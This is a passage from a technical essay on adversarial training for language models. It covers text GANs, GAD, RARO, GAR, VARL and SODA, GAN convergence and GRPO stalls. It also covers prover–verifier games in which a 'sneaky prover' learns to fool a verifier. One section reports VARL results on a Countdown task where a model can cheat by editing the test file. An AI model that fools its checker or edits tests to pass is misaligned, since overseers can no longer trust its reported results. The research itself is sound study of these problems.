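- The discriminator scores the text after every token, and the generator gets $2D-1$ as its reward each time. Early in training any whole sentence is obviously fake, so a single reward at the end would teach the generator nothing, but the first few words may still pass.
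- Large batches average out some of the noise in the policy gradient.
- Standard regularisation, such as dropout and weight decay, restrains the discriminator.

On sentences from Wikipedia, ScratchGAN did slightly better than maximum likelihood on a measure that summarises each sentence numerically and compares the real set with the generated set. On news its perplexity was 154, against 42 for maximum likelihood and 5,725 for random guessing. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step. Maximum likelihood has an advantage here because it optimises perplexity directly, but the gap is large. A network can evidently learn a good deal of English from scratch by training against a discriminator, though it learns more from maximum likelihood.

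### Are GANs overkill for text?

Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai offer a theoretical explanation in *Are GANs Overkill for NLP?* (2022). They argue that maximum likelihood training already makes a model's text hard to distinguish from real text, and does so more efficiently than a GAN.

The core of the argument is that a successful discriminator shows how to raise the likelihood. Let $q(x)$ be the model's probability for text $x$, and let a discriminator give each text a number $f(x)$ between 0 and 1. Suppose its average is higher by $a$ on real text than on the model's. Then reweighting the model improves it:

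$$q'(x) = \frac{q(x)\,e^{\eta f(x)}}{\sum_{x'} q(x')\,e^{\eta f(x')}}$$

With $\eta = 4a$, Hoeffding's lemma guarantees that the average log-likelihood of real text rises by at least $2a^2$. Say the model writes types A and B equally often, while 80% of real text is type A. A discriminator that outputs 1 for A and 0 for B has $a = 0.3$. Reweighting with $\eta = 1.2$ raises the model's share of A to 77% and the log-likelihood by 0.19, just above the guaranteed 0.18.

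So if no such reweighting can raise a model's likelihood, no discriminator of that kind can tell the model's text from real text. The denominator sums over every possible text, which is far too many to compute. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore also consider discriminators that judge one next token at a time. A language model's output layer can easily do this kind of reweighting, because it amounts to adding $\eta f$ to the raw token scores.

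This is a good argument against using a GAN to imitate text when the likelihood is easy to calculate, but it applies much less to provers. A prover's reward depends on whether its solution is right, and raising the likelihood of existing solutions does not replace finding better ones. The poor record of text GANs is therefore evidence mainly against training on source labels.

### Imitating an expert

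Work on imitation provides the link to today's systems. In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a policy (a model that chooses actions) learns to behave like an expert. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and reinforcement learning uses the discriminator's output as the reward, so nobody has to write down what good behaviour is. SeqGAN fits the same description if the actions are words and the expert is whoever wrote the training text.

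*Escaping the Verifier* gives a reason to prefer this approach for models that reason before they answer. Suppose a model writes a chain of reasoning $z$ and then an answer $a$ to a question $q$. The likelihood of an expert's answer is

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(a, z \mid q)$$

and the sum covers every chain of reasoning that could lead to the answer. Maximum likelihood becomes impractical, so the efficiency argument no longer applies. The paper's alternative is to learn a reward $r_\phi(a,q)$, where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the reward model. If the policy is the best possible one for this reward under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the log-likelihood of the expert's answers has the gradient

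$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big]\Big)$$

Following this gradient raises the reward for the expert's answers and lowers it for the policy's, as a discriminator's update does. Adversarial training can therefore pursue maximum likelihood even when the likelihood can't be calculated. Real training only approximates this, because the reward changes again before the policy becomes fully optimal.

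### Four recent systems

**GAD.** Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, wanted a small open model to learn from GPT-5-Chat, which gives outsiders its text but not its token probabilities. Their discriminator is a copy of the student model with an extra output that gives each response a score. For a teacher response $y_t$ and a student response $y_s$, its loss is

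$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_t) - D(y_s)\big)$$

Apart from the sign, this is the comparison Kirchner and colleagues use for their verifier, with "teacher" and "student" in place of "correct" and "incorrect". The student's reward is its score, and GRPO trains the student to increase that reward.

GPT-4o graded the responses. GAD raised a 14-billion-parameter student's score from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. Fine-tuning on the same teacher responses raised it to 50.6. On Dolly, a set of instructions from a different source, fine-tuning lowered the score from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4. Human graders preferred GAD's responses more than half the time in almost all comparisons. GAD's responses were also longer, averaging 439 tokens on the main test, compared with 319 after fine-tuning. Graders often favour longer answers, so length may account for some of the gain.

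**RARO**, the system from *Escaping the Verifier*, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The critic sees an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or calls a tie. On mathematics, it gets a reward of 1 for a right pick and 0.55 for a tie, so it does best to call a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. The policy gets 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

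| Task | RARO | Best method without a checker | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (make 24 from four numbers), 1.5 billion parameters | 54.4% | 40.7% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath (general mathematics), 7 billion | 57.5% | 49.3% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion | 25.0% | 5.9% | Not possible |

These are impressive results for a critic trained only on labels of who wrote each answer. On DeepMath, however, the source label is nearly a correctness label, because the expert's answer is just the correct final answer, without the working. The critic has little basis for telling the policy's answer from the expert's unless the policy's answer is wrong. Source labels would be less informative about correctness if the expert made mistakes or if the critic could recognize the expert by style.

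The critic also stayed useful after training, whereas a discriminator at the ideal GAN equilibrium could not have helped choose between answers. When the policy wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath question and the critic chose between them in a knockout tournament, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

**GAR.** *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* cuts a model's reasoning into slices of at most about 320 tokens. A discriminator writes a brief analysis of each slice, then decides whether the slice is sound. The reasoning model's reward is the share of slices that pass, plus 1 if the final answer is right.

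The discriminator has two rewards. The first is the usual GAN objective, for distinguishing the model's slices from slices of reference solutions. The second, with half the weight, is for matching its verdict on a slice to whether the final answer is correct. The second reward is noisy because a sound slice can belong to a solution that goes wrong later.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 54.0% to 61.3%. The paper adds the components one at a time:

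| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | 56.3% |
| With an ordinary language model as a fixed critic | 56.7% |
| With GAR's discriminator, fixed | 58.6% |
| With the discriminator trained on agreement with correctness | 59.4% |
| With the discriminator trained on source | 60.2% |
| With the discriminator trained on both | 61.3% |

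Training the discriminator alongside the model, rather than keeping it fixed, raised the score by 2.7 points on AIME 2024 and 2.3 points on AIME 2025. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each problem counts for 3.3 points. Averaging over 30 runs removes some of the noise but can't make up for the small number of problems. The 0.8-point gap between the two kinds of label is too small to show that either is better.

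**VARL.** In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) compute an output's reward by multiplying two scores. The first is 1 if the output passes a correctness check and 0 if it fails. The second is a discriminator's probability that the output came from a set of demonstrations, most of them written by people. Only correct outputs are rewarded, and those that resemble the demonstrations get a higher reward.

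In the previous section, the optimal discriminator trained on source labels scored wrong answers above right ones once the generator had become more accurate than the reference text. Multiplying the discriminator's score by a correctness check solves this problem because wrong answers then get zero reward. Damani and colleagues also train the discriminator only on the model outputs that pass the check, so it can't distinguish them from the reference text simply by spotting errors.

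VARL raised accuracy at fixing bugs in Python programs from 50% to 65%, close to the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. Its edits stayed about as small as a human programmer's, while ordinary reinforcement learning tended to rewrite the whole program. In story writing, where another language model's preference replaced the correctness check, VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. On a version of Countdown in which the model can cheat by editing the test file, accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with very little cheating.

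| System | What the learned judge's labels record | Separate correctness reward | Judge reasons before its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | Source | None | No |
| RARO | Source | None | Yes |
| GAR | Source and correctness | Right final answer | Briefly |
| VARL | Source | Correctness check (a preference model for stories) | No |

Strictly, a judge is a verifier in a prover–verifier game only if it learns to check correctness. GAR's discriminator partly meets this definition. VARL checks correctness, but with a separate component that doesn't learn. The four successes show that language models can learn from a changing judge, but not that the judge becomes sound, because none of the four has a sneaky prover.

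### What changed after 2019?

Some of the change may come from how the results were measured. *Language GANs Falling Short* objected to scores that ignore diversity, and GPT-4o's grades for GAD ignore it too. Ye and colleagues compared their models only at temperature 0.8, so we don't know whether a lower temperature would have helped the fine-tuned student catch up. The objection matters less for mathematics, where accuracy is the goal. Damani and colleagues did measure diversity, and found that VARL's stories were more varied than those from ordinary reinforcement learning.

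The clearest test is of whether a correctness reward is needed. When Damani and colleagues removed the correctness check from VARL and trained on the discriminator alone, accuracy at fixing bugs did not improve, and accuracy on their version of Countdown barely did. But RARO made large gains on ordinary Countdown without a correctness reward. RARO's critic reasons and compares the expert's answer with the policy's, whereas VARL's discriminator scores one output at a time. The models, the amount of data and the demonstrations also differed, and a tenth of VARL's Countdown demonstrations were examples of cheating. No experiment shows which of these differences matters. GAR's results also hint that a learned judge can sometimes work without a correctness reward. With no reward for final answers and only three slices of reasoning per attempt, GAR reached 57.7% on AIME 2024 after 6 hours of training,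 compared with 56.3% after 16 hours for ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Escaping the Verifier* isolates the effect of the critic's reasoning by removing it. Without it, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on DeepMath was 35.9% instead of 41.3%, about the same as with fine-tuning on the expert's answers (35.7%). The critic had begun to call every comparison a tie. But reasoning can't explain the recent successes in general, since the discriminators in GAD and VARL output a score without writing any. It probably matters most when the judge has to work through a problem to recognise a good answer.

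KL penalties look less important. They can help keep training stable, but they don't replace the discriminator. GAD and RARO both use a very weak penalty, with a weight of 0.001, and VARL used none on two of its three tasks. On the third, story writing, Damani and colleagues found that Llama models did not train stably without one. They also tried ordinary reinforcement learning with several penalty weights, and even with the strongest, the stories were less like human ones than VARL's.

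That leaves the pretrained starting point, which all four systems share. I expect it matters most, but the evidence doesn't test it.

 

The closest test is removing parts of GAD's warm-up, an epoch in which the student trains on the teacher's responses while the discriminator learns to tell the student's responses from the teacher's. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full warm-up and 49.7 without the student's part. Without the discriminator's part, it scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from plain fine-tuning. The student and discriminator were both capable language models even before the warm-up, so the test provides little evidence about starting from nothing.

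The mere presence of pretraining also can't be the whole explanation, because SeqGAN was pretrained too, though on a much smaller scale. The news data set in the early comparisons has 300,000 sentences and a vocabulary of 5,700 words, and a generator trained on it often produced incoherent sentences. A modern model's first attempts already include good answers for a policy gradient to reinforce, and a discriminator built from the same model starts out able to process them. An experiment could test this explanation by keeping the adversarial method fixed and varying only the amount of pretraining.

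## Why does adversarial training oscillate or stall, and do language models avoid it?

GAN training oscillates because the best update for each network depends on the other network, and both keep changing. It stalls when the discriminator becomes so accurate that small changes to a generated sample no longer affect its score. Language models can oscillate too, though apparently less on tasks with right answers. They stall in a different way, when a prover's attempts at a problem all get the same score and it learns nothing from that problem. When the scores are nearly the same, a common training algorithm turns the small differences into full-strength updates.

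### A GAN with two weights

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the GAN to a very small example in which training can still fail to converge. The real data are all 0. The generator has a single weight $t$ and always outputs $t$. The discriminator has a single weight $s$ and gives any point $x$ the score $sx$. They call this the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability at one point.

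With the simplest loss, a linear one, the generator tries to raise the score of its own point, $st$, and the discriminator tries to lower it. The real point always scores 0. The derivative of $st$ is $s$ with respect to $t$, and $t$ with respect to $s$. If both networks update at once with a step size of 0.1, then

$$t \leftarrow t + 0.1\,s, \qquad s \leftarrow s - 0.1\,t$$

The only equilibrium is $t = s = 0$, where the generator sits on the data and the discriminator is flat. Starting from $t = 1$ with a flat discriminator, the two weights go round it:

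| Step | Generator's position $t$ | Discriminator's slope $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | 0.06 |
| 47 | −0.04 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | 0.01 |

At first the discriminator tilts so that points further left score higher, and the generator moves left towards the data. By step 16 the generator has almost reached the data, but the discriminator's slope is near its steepest, so the generator overshoots. The slope starts to flatten only after the generator has passed the data, so it is still pushing the generator left when the generator needs to move right.

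Each turn also ends further out than it began. The new squared distance from equilibrium is

$$(t + 0.1s)^2 + (s - 0.1t)^2 = 1.01\,(t^2 + s^2)$$

because the cross terms cancel. It grows by 1% a step, or 2.7-fold in 100 steps. Smaller steps reduce the growth but not the circling. At a step size of 0.001, the squared distance grows by only 0.6% per turn, and a turn takes about 6,300 steps. Mescheder and colleagues prove that with infinitely small steps the distance never changes at all.

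Most GANs update the two networks alternately, which stops the growth in this example but leaves the networks circling in a stable loop. Extra discriminator updates for each generator update only make them circle faster. Giving the two networks different learning rates did not help either. The non-saturating loss brings them to equilibrium in the limit of infinitely small steps, but extremely slowly.

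The circling happens because nothing pushes the discriminator to become flat. When the generator matches the data exactly, $t = 0$, so the discriminator's update is zero and its slope doesn't change. Any remaining slope then pushes the generator away again. Something similar can happen with images, because realistic images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A discriminator can slope steeply away from the sheet without increasing its loss on the data. Earlier work showed that, under some further assumptions, GANs converge near the equilibrium if the real and generated distributions are spread smoothly over the whole space. Circling is therefore not inevitable, but image GANs usually don't meet this smoothness condition.

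A gradient penalty supplies the missing push by charging the discriminator for its slope. Here the charge is $\frac{\gamma}{2}s^2$, where $\gamma$ is the penalty's weight. With $\gamma = 1$ the discriminator's update becomes

$$s \leftarrow s - 0.1\,t - 0.1\,s = 0.9\,s - 0.1\,t$$

The squared distance now shrinks by 9% a step in the long-run average. (The two updates form a matrix with complex eigenvalues, whose squared magnitude equals the determinant, $1 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.91$.) Single steps can still increase it, as the first step from $t = 1$, $s = 0$ does, but after 100 steps it is below a ten-thousandth of its starting value.

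### When the discriminator is too good

The Dirac-GAN also shows how training can stall. With the original GAN loss and an optimal discriminator, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its samples and the data. For a real point at 0 and a fake at $t$, this divergence is $\log 2$ whether $t$ is 5 or 0.001, and it drops to zero only when the two points coincide. Moving the fake from 5 to 4 therefore doesn't reduce the loss, so the generator gets no gradient towards the real point.

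Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou argued in 2017 that, in image GANs, real and generated images lie on thin sheets in pixel space that barely overlap, so a good enough discriminator can separate them perfectly. It then outputs nearly 0 for every generated image and for all images close to it. The generator learns only from how the discriminator's output changes with each pixel, so it gets almost no gradient when that output barely changes around the image.

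The non-saturating loss fixes only the part of the vanishing-gradient problem that comes from converting the discriminator's raw output into a probability. If the raw output is itself flat around the sample, the generator still gets no gradient. Goodfellow's convergence proof assumes an optimal discriminator, but an optimal discriminator may give the generator no gradient to learn from.

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the Wasserstein GAN the same year. Its generator instead minimises the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the two points this distance is $|t|$, so a fake at $t = 4$ is better than one at $t = 5$, and one at $t = 0.001$ is better still. To estimate the distance, the discriminator uses the linear loss under a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much its score can change per unit of distance.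 With a limit of 1, the best discriminator for a fake at $t = 5$ has a slope of −1 and pulls the generator towards the data as hard as it would at $t = 0.1$, so a better discriminator now helps the generator.

But the linear loss also produced the circling. A Wasserstein GAN converges if the discriminator trains to completion before every generator step, but Mescheder and colleagues show that it need not converge with any fixed number of discriminator updates. WGAN-GP, a popular variant, replaces the hard limit on the discriminator's slope with a penalty that pulls the slope towards 1. It need not converge either, because the slope has to be 0 at equilibrium.

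### A modern baseline

The most thorough recent attempt to make GANs dependable is R3GAN, from Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*. Its discriminator raises, and its generator lowers,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(D(x) - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is a real image and $G(z)$ a generated one. *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) calls a discriminator relativistic if its verdict depends on the difference between a real sample's score and a fake one's. Kirchner's verifier and the discriminator in GAD train on the same kind of comparison, so this part of the recipe has already reached language models.

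R3GAN adds two gradient penalties. $R_1$ applies to real images and $R_2$ to generated ones:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big]$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the relativistic loss with either penalty converges if training starts close enough to equilibrium. They also prove that without a penalty it can fail to converge, for example when the data shrink towards a single point as in the Dirac-GAN.

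Real training starts a long way from equilibrium, and there a single penalty was not always enough. They tested combinations on StackedMNIST, which contains 1,000 equally common kinds of image:

| Loss | Penalties | Kinds of image produced |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | $R_1$ | Training diverged |
| Relativistic | $R_1$ | Training diverged |
| Original GAN | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 |
| Relativistic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 |

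Varying the weight of $R_1$ from 0.1 to 100 did not make training with the relativistic loss stable. In the runs that diverged, the discriminator's gradient exploded on generated images, where $R_1$ does not limit it. So in this test, the pair of penalties made training stable, and the relativistic loss then added the variety that had been missing.

On photographs of faces the loss mattered less. Huang and colleagues began with StyleGAN2, an image GAN, and removed its special tricks. The stripped-down version trained stably with $R_1$ alone, but its Fréchet Inception distance, which compares statistics of real and generated images and is better when lower, rose from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and a modern network design then lowered it to 7.05. The new loss mainly helped by letting the researchers redesign the networks without the old tricks. After full training, R3GAN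 reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

GANs can train reliably with a suitable loss and penalties, so calling them unstable by nature would be too strong. But the penalties limit how fast the discriminator's score changes as pixels change, and a policy gradient never uses that rate of change.

### Circling without slopes

A small example suggests that a language model can circle even though it learns only from the discriminator's scores, not its gradients. Suppose half of the reference texts open with a greeting, and the model's texts do so with probability $p$. The discriminator scores a greeting $s$ points higher than no greeting. When $s$ is positive, the policy gradient raises $p$. When $p$ is above one half, a greeting is evidence that the model wrote the text, so the discriminator's training lowers $s$. Let $t = p - \frac{1}{2}$. Then $t$ changes in the direction of $s$'s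 sign and $s$ changes in the direction opposite to $t$'s sign, as in the Dirac-GAN, so the average updates circle in the same way near the equilibrium.

Damani and colleagues saw a very similar problem in VARL, with story length instead of greetings. When their discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and they report large swings in the length of the model's stories during training. They then gave the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead, written by another language model. Training became steadier and the reward rose. They also chose a bounded reward, the discriminator's probability, because unbounded rewards can make policy gradients very noisy. Even so, they list instability among the method's main remaining problems and say that engineering effort reduced but did not eliminate it.

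RARO's rewards for its policy and critic were stable on Countdown and on DeepMath with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Escaping the Verifier* reports that both rewards oscillated on poetry with a 7-billion-parameter model. The score on held-out prompts also oscillated, although it rose overall. One possible reason for the difference is that the source label on DeepMath is almost a correctness label, as the previous section explained. A correct answer stays correct however often the policy gives it, so training does not push the critic to start rejecting it, whereas a poetic style that the policy overuses becomes evidence that the policy wrote the poem.

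Another possible reason is the reward for calling a tie. The critic earned 0.55 for calling a tie on the mathematics tasks, slightly more than it could expect from guessing, but only 0.5 on poetry, the same as it could expect from guessing. It therefore had little incentive to call a tie when it couldn't tell the poems apart. The poems are also longer and the model larger, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

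Correctness labels should only partly protect a prover–verifier game in the same way. If wrong solutions happen to share a stylistic feature, the verifier can learn to penalise it. The sneaky prover can then drop the feature and return to it later, once the verifier no longer penalises it. A penalty on the size of the scores would damp these swings, because in the greeting example a penalty on $s^2$ has the same effect as the gradient penalty in the Dirac-GAN. Kirchner's verifier has such a penalty, on $V^2$, though its stated purpose is to keep the scores centred.

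Some language-model runs may also be too short to show the problem. Cui and colleagues analyse a GAD run, discussed below, that lasted 1,500 steps. In the Dirac-GAN with a step size of 0.001, 1,500 steps cover less than a quarter of a turn, so the generator would still be moving towards the data. Step sizes in a toy model don't translate into learning rates for a language model, so this is only a reason to treat a smooth curve over one epoch as weak evidence that a longer run would settle.

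### How GRPO stalls, and what it magnifies

The table applies GRPO's advantage formula, which divides by the group's standard deviation, to four groups of four solutions.

| Scores from the judge | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.010, 0.011, 0.012, 0.013 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.015, 0.011, 0.012, 0.013 | 1.52, −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 |

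The case in the top row, where the model learns nothing, is the closest thing to a vanishing gradient in prover training. It happens when the scores are equal, whether they are high or low.

The middle two rows have the same advantages, although the scores in one are spread 300 times as widely as in the other. This improves on GANs in one respect, because a discriminator that gives every fake about 0.01 may leave a generator with hardly any gradient, while GRPO restores the update to its usual size. But the division enlarges a gap of 0.001 by the same amount whether it reflects quality or noise. The last row repeats the row above it with an error of 0.005 in the first score, which gives the worst solution the highest advantage. The same error in the widely spread group would leave the first solution's advantage at −1.34.

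Kirchner's preferred reward has a similar problem, even though it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It gives −1 to any solution that scores below average, however small the shortfall. For four correct helpful solutions with the scores in the third row, the rewards are −1, −1, 0.0005 and 0.0015, so a difference of 0.001 between the middle two scores becomes a difference of about 1 in reward. If the verifier gave all solutions almost the same score, this reward would be mostly noise. The reward that puts the role first would still separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, yet it worked worse in practice, so nearly equal scores were probably not the main difficulty in those experiments.

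A nearly perfect verifier also affects training differently from a nearly perfect GAN discriminator. Suppose a verifier gives every correct solution 1 and every wrong one 0. A helpful prover that solves a problem in some of its attempts still gets a clear signal, because its group of attempts contains both scores. Only the sneaky prover stalls, because all its wrong solutions score 0 and it gets no signal about which are more convincing. The game is meant to end this way, and the stall is a problem only if the verifier has learned to reject the current sneaky prover's solutions without being sound in general. The sneaky prover then stops finding the solutions that would expose the verifier's remaining gaps.

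#### Flat groups in practice

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often nearly flat groups occur in GAD, where a student model learns from a teacher's responses. A group counted as nearly flat if the standard deviation of its scores was less than 15% of the standard deviation across all groups at that step. With a 3-billion-parameter student, about 8.5% of groups were nearly flat, and this share barely changed over the run. With a looser threshold of 25%, the share was about 15%.

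They trace the problem to what the discriminator learns. Its loss rewards it for scoring the teacher's response above the student's, but not for ranking the student's responses against one another. For a given mean student score, the loss is lowest when the student's responses tie. Suppose the teacher's response scores 2 and two student responses both score 0. The average loss is $\log(1 + e^{-2})$, or 0.127. If the student responses score −1 and 1 instead, the average loss rises to 0.181. A discriminator can therefore lower its loss while becoming less useful to a student that learns by comparing its own responses.

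Cui and colleagues make two changes. While training the discriminator, they add a penalty that pushes each group's sorted scores towards the spacing of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Before computing advantages, they standardise the scores and raise their absolute values to the power 1.5, keeping the signs, which widens the gaps between clear winners and the rest. The share of flat groups fell below 2%, and each remaining one consisted of eight identical responses. When the researchers added 10% noise, the top-scoring response still ranked first in 91% of groups, up from 80%. The student's score from a language-model grader rose from 48.4 to 50.2.

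Wider spacing helps only if the noise doesn't grow with it, because GRPO divides by the spread anyway. The penalty also applies to groups whose responses are all about equally good, where it pushes the discriminator to score similar responses differently. This may be why the penalty alone lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 47.5 after one epoch and helped only after a second, when the score reached 49.6. Still, the combination beat GAD for every student and test set in the main comparison. Sampling twice as many responses per group made flat groups only slightly less common in GAD, so a bigger group is not an easy substitute.

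#### Is GAD unstable?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about GAD in *SODA*. They write that it is severely unstable. In their account, the reward saturates and the gradients vanish if the discriminator becomes too strong, and the feedback is uninformative if it is too weak. This standard description of a GAN fits GAD imperfectly, because GAD's student learns from the discriminator's raw score, which has no upper limit, and GRPO rescales the scores within each group. A strong discriminator therefore stops the student learning from a group only if it gives all the responses in that group the same score. Cui and colleagues' measurements suggest that this happens in a minority of groups. Chen and colleagues argue mostly from the general difficulties of adversarial training, and they took GAD's quality scores from Ye and colleagues' paper.

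The proposed alternative, SODA, is better supported than the diagnosis. SODA collects the student's responses once, before training, and pairs each with the teacher's response to the same prompt. After a short warm-up, it trains the student with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses and needs no separate judge. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average, and took about 4 hours instead of 40. Replacing the stored responses with fresh ones halfway through training made the results worse.

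A model imitating a much stronger teacher may therefore not need a judge that keeps adapting, and may avoid the instability that comes with one. SODA's shortcut suits prover–verifier games less well. It works because the student's early responses are reliably worse than the teacher's, and it doesn't produce a judge. A verifier has to withstand a prover that learns new ways to fool it, and a fixed set of old mistakes can't represent those.

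### Judging answers singly or in pairs

At the ideal end of GAN training, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input, and the generator gets no gradient because a constant output has no slope. If a language model that reasons before giving a verdict can't tell the policy's answers from the expert's, it will instead say "expert" about half the time, so the policy's reward is randomly 0 or 1. The average reward is a constant 1/2, but the randomness adds noise to every update.

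RARO's first design had this problem. Its critic looked at one answer at a time, and *Escaping the Verifier* reports high-variance rewards during training. In the final design, the critic compares two answers, and after about 150 steps it called a tie in roughly 70% of comparisons. Since the policy gets 0.6 for a tie, most of its rewards are identical. If the critic is right and wrong equally often in the other 30%, the variance of the reward is 0.08, compared with 0.25 if the reward were 0 or 1 with equal probability.

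| Critic (1.5 billion parameters) | DeepMath accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Compares two answers, no ties | 38.6% |
| Compares two answers, ties allowed | 41.3% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the gain from ties alone could be chance, while the gain from the whole change is more convincing. Setting the critic's reward for a tie at 0.52, 0.55 or 0.60 moved validation accuracy by only about one point.

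Ties can also stall training. If the critic calls every comparison a tie, every reward is 0.6, so every advantage is zero. This happened when the researchers removed the critic's reasoning, as described in the previous section, and at the end of a run without replay, after large swings in the critic's reward. RARO also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which the researchers found to introduce bias. A useful side effect is that small differences in reward stay small.

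Kirchner's verifier trains on pairs of solutions but scores each one separately, which is necessary if people are going to use it on a single solution without a known answer for comparison. It could still compare two of the prover's own solutions during training. The network also computes its scores directly as numbers, so they don't have the random noise of a sampled verdict.

### Training in rounds

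RARO uses one language model for both roles and updates them together in the same batch. In the Dirac-GAN, simultaneous updates are the ones that spiral outwards. Kirchner and colleagues go to the other extreme and train in long rounds. The verifier's phase is ordinary supervised learning, and the prover's is ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward. Each model's target stays fixed during its phase, so the step-by-step circling of the Dirac-GAN can't occur.

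Starting each round from the original weights goes further. In the Dirac-GAN, the generator overshoots because the discriminator still has the slope it built up earlier. Restarting removes any such slope from the verifier and any tricks the prover learned in earlier rounds, but every round then repeats thousands of training steps.

Training in rounds doesn't guarantee that the game settles, though. In the Dirac-GAN, a generator facing a fixed slope of −1 would move left for as long as the round lasted. A new discriminator trained only on the final position would then slope the other way, and the next generator would move far to the right, so the game would jump from side to side instead of circling. Keeping earlier samples reduces these jumps, because a linear discriminator trained on fakes at both −1 and 1 can't improve by sloping in either direction. Stopping a round early also limits how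 far the prover can move.

Kirchner and colleagues' results fit this description. Within each round, both the helpful and the sneaky prover's solutions became steadily more convincing to the fixed verifier, with no sign of circling. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose but fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shares its weights with the sneaky prover. They report no run with continuous updates for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the stability comes from training in rounds and how much from pretrained models or small steps.

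### How strong should the verifier be?

Experience with GANs suggests keeping the two networks in balance, since a generator learns little from a weak discriminator and may get no gradient from a very strong one. Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size, measured by pretraining compute relative to the prover's, and also found problems when the verifier was too small or too large.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | What happened |
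|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, solutions that are hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Much the same course of training at every size |
| Equal | Accurate provers, but no gain in the verifier's robustness and solutions that are hard to follow |

The failure was easy to see at the smallest size. One problem asked for the age of a girl's father, which is 45. The prover's solution opened with many sentences about defining useful concepts, then added up money and concluded that he had paid $385. A verifier this weak may be unable to check the mathematics at all, in which case no amount of training against it would help.

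The failure at equal size looks less like a GAN's because the prover became accurate. If the large verifier had left it without a signal, it should have learned little. But the verifier did not become harder to fool, and the solutions did not become clear. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily imitate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. The finding about clarity is less certain because the tests of human readers at this size came from a pilot study with 10 people, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved with practice or grown tired.

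The comparison also depends on tuning. Kirchner and colleagues mainly adjusted the share of solutions from each earlier round in the verifier's data. They chose this setting for a verifier size of 1/1,000 and reused it at the other sizes, so the smallest and largest verifiers may have failed partly because it did not suit them. The researchers say they cannot rule this out.

In their runs without roles, where the prover's only reward is the verifier's score, verifiers in a similar middle range, about 1/300 to 1/100 of the prover's size, gained the most robustness from repeated rounds. Smaller verifiers and the equal-sized one gained less. They tuned the mixture separately for these runs, but again only at 1/1,000. Up to 1/100, larger verifiers also needed fewer rounds before the prover could train on their scores for 8,000 steps without ruining its accuracy. A moderately smaller verifier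 is therefore a reasonable starting point for school mathematics, but a team working on another task would need to tune the mixture at each size before concluding much from a failure with a very small or very large verifier.

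## What happens when the judge memorises its training data?

A GAN's discriminator trains on a limited collection of real images, and if it sees them often enough it can memorise them. It then rejects everything else, including real images it hasn't seen, and its feedback no longer reflects what real images have in common. GAN researchers have measured this problem and can largely correct it, except on very small data sets. A verifier is less likely to memorise its training data because the prover keeps writing new solutions for it to judge, but it could still memorise the answers to its training problems. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much this happens when a verifier trains alongside a prover.

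### Why a finite data set invites memorising

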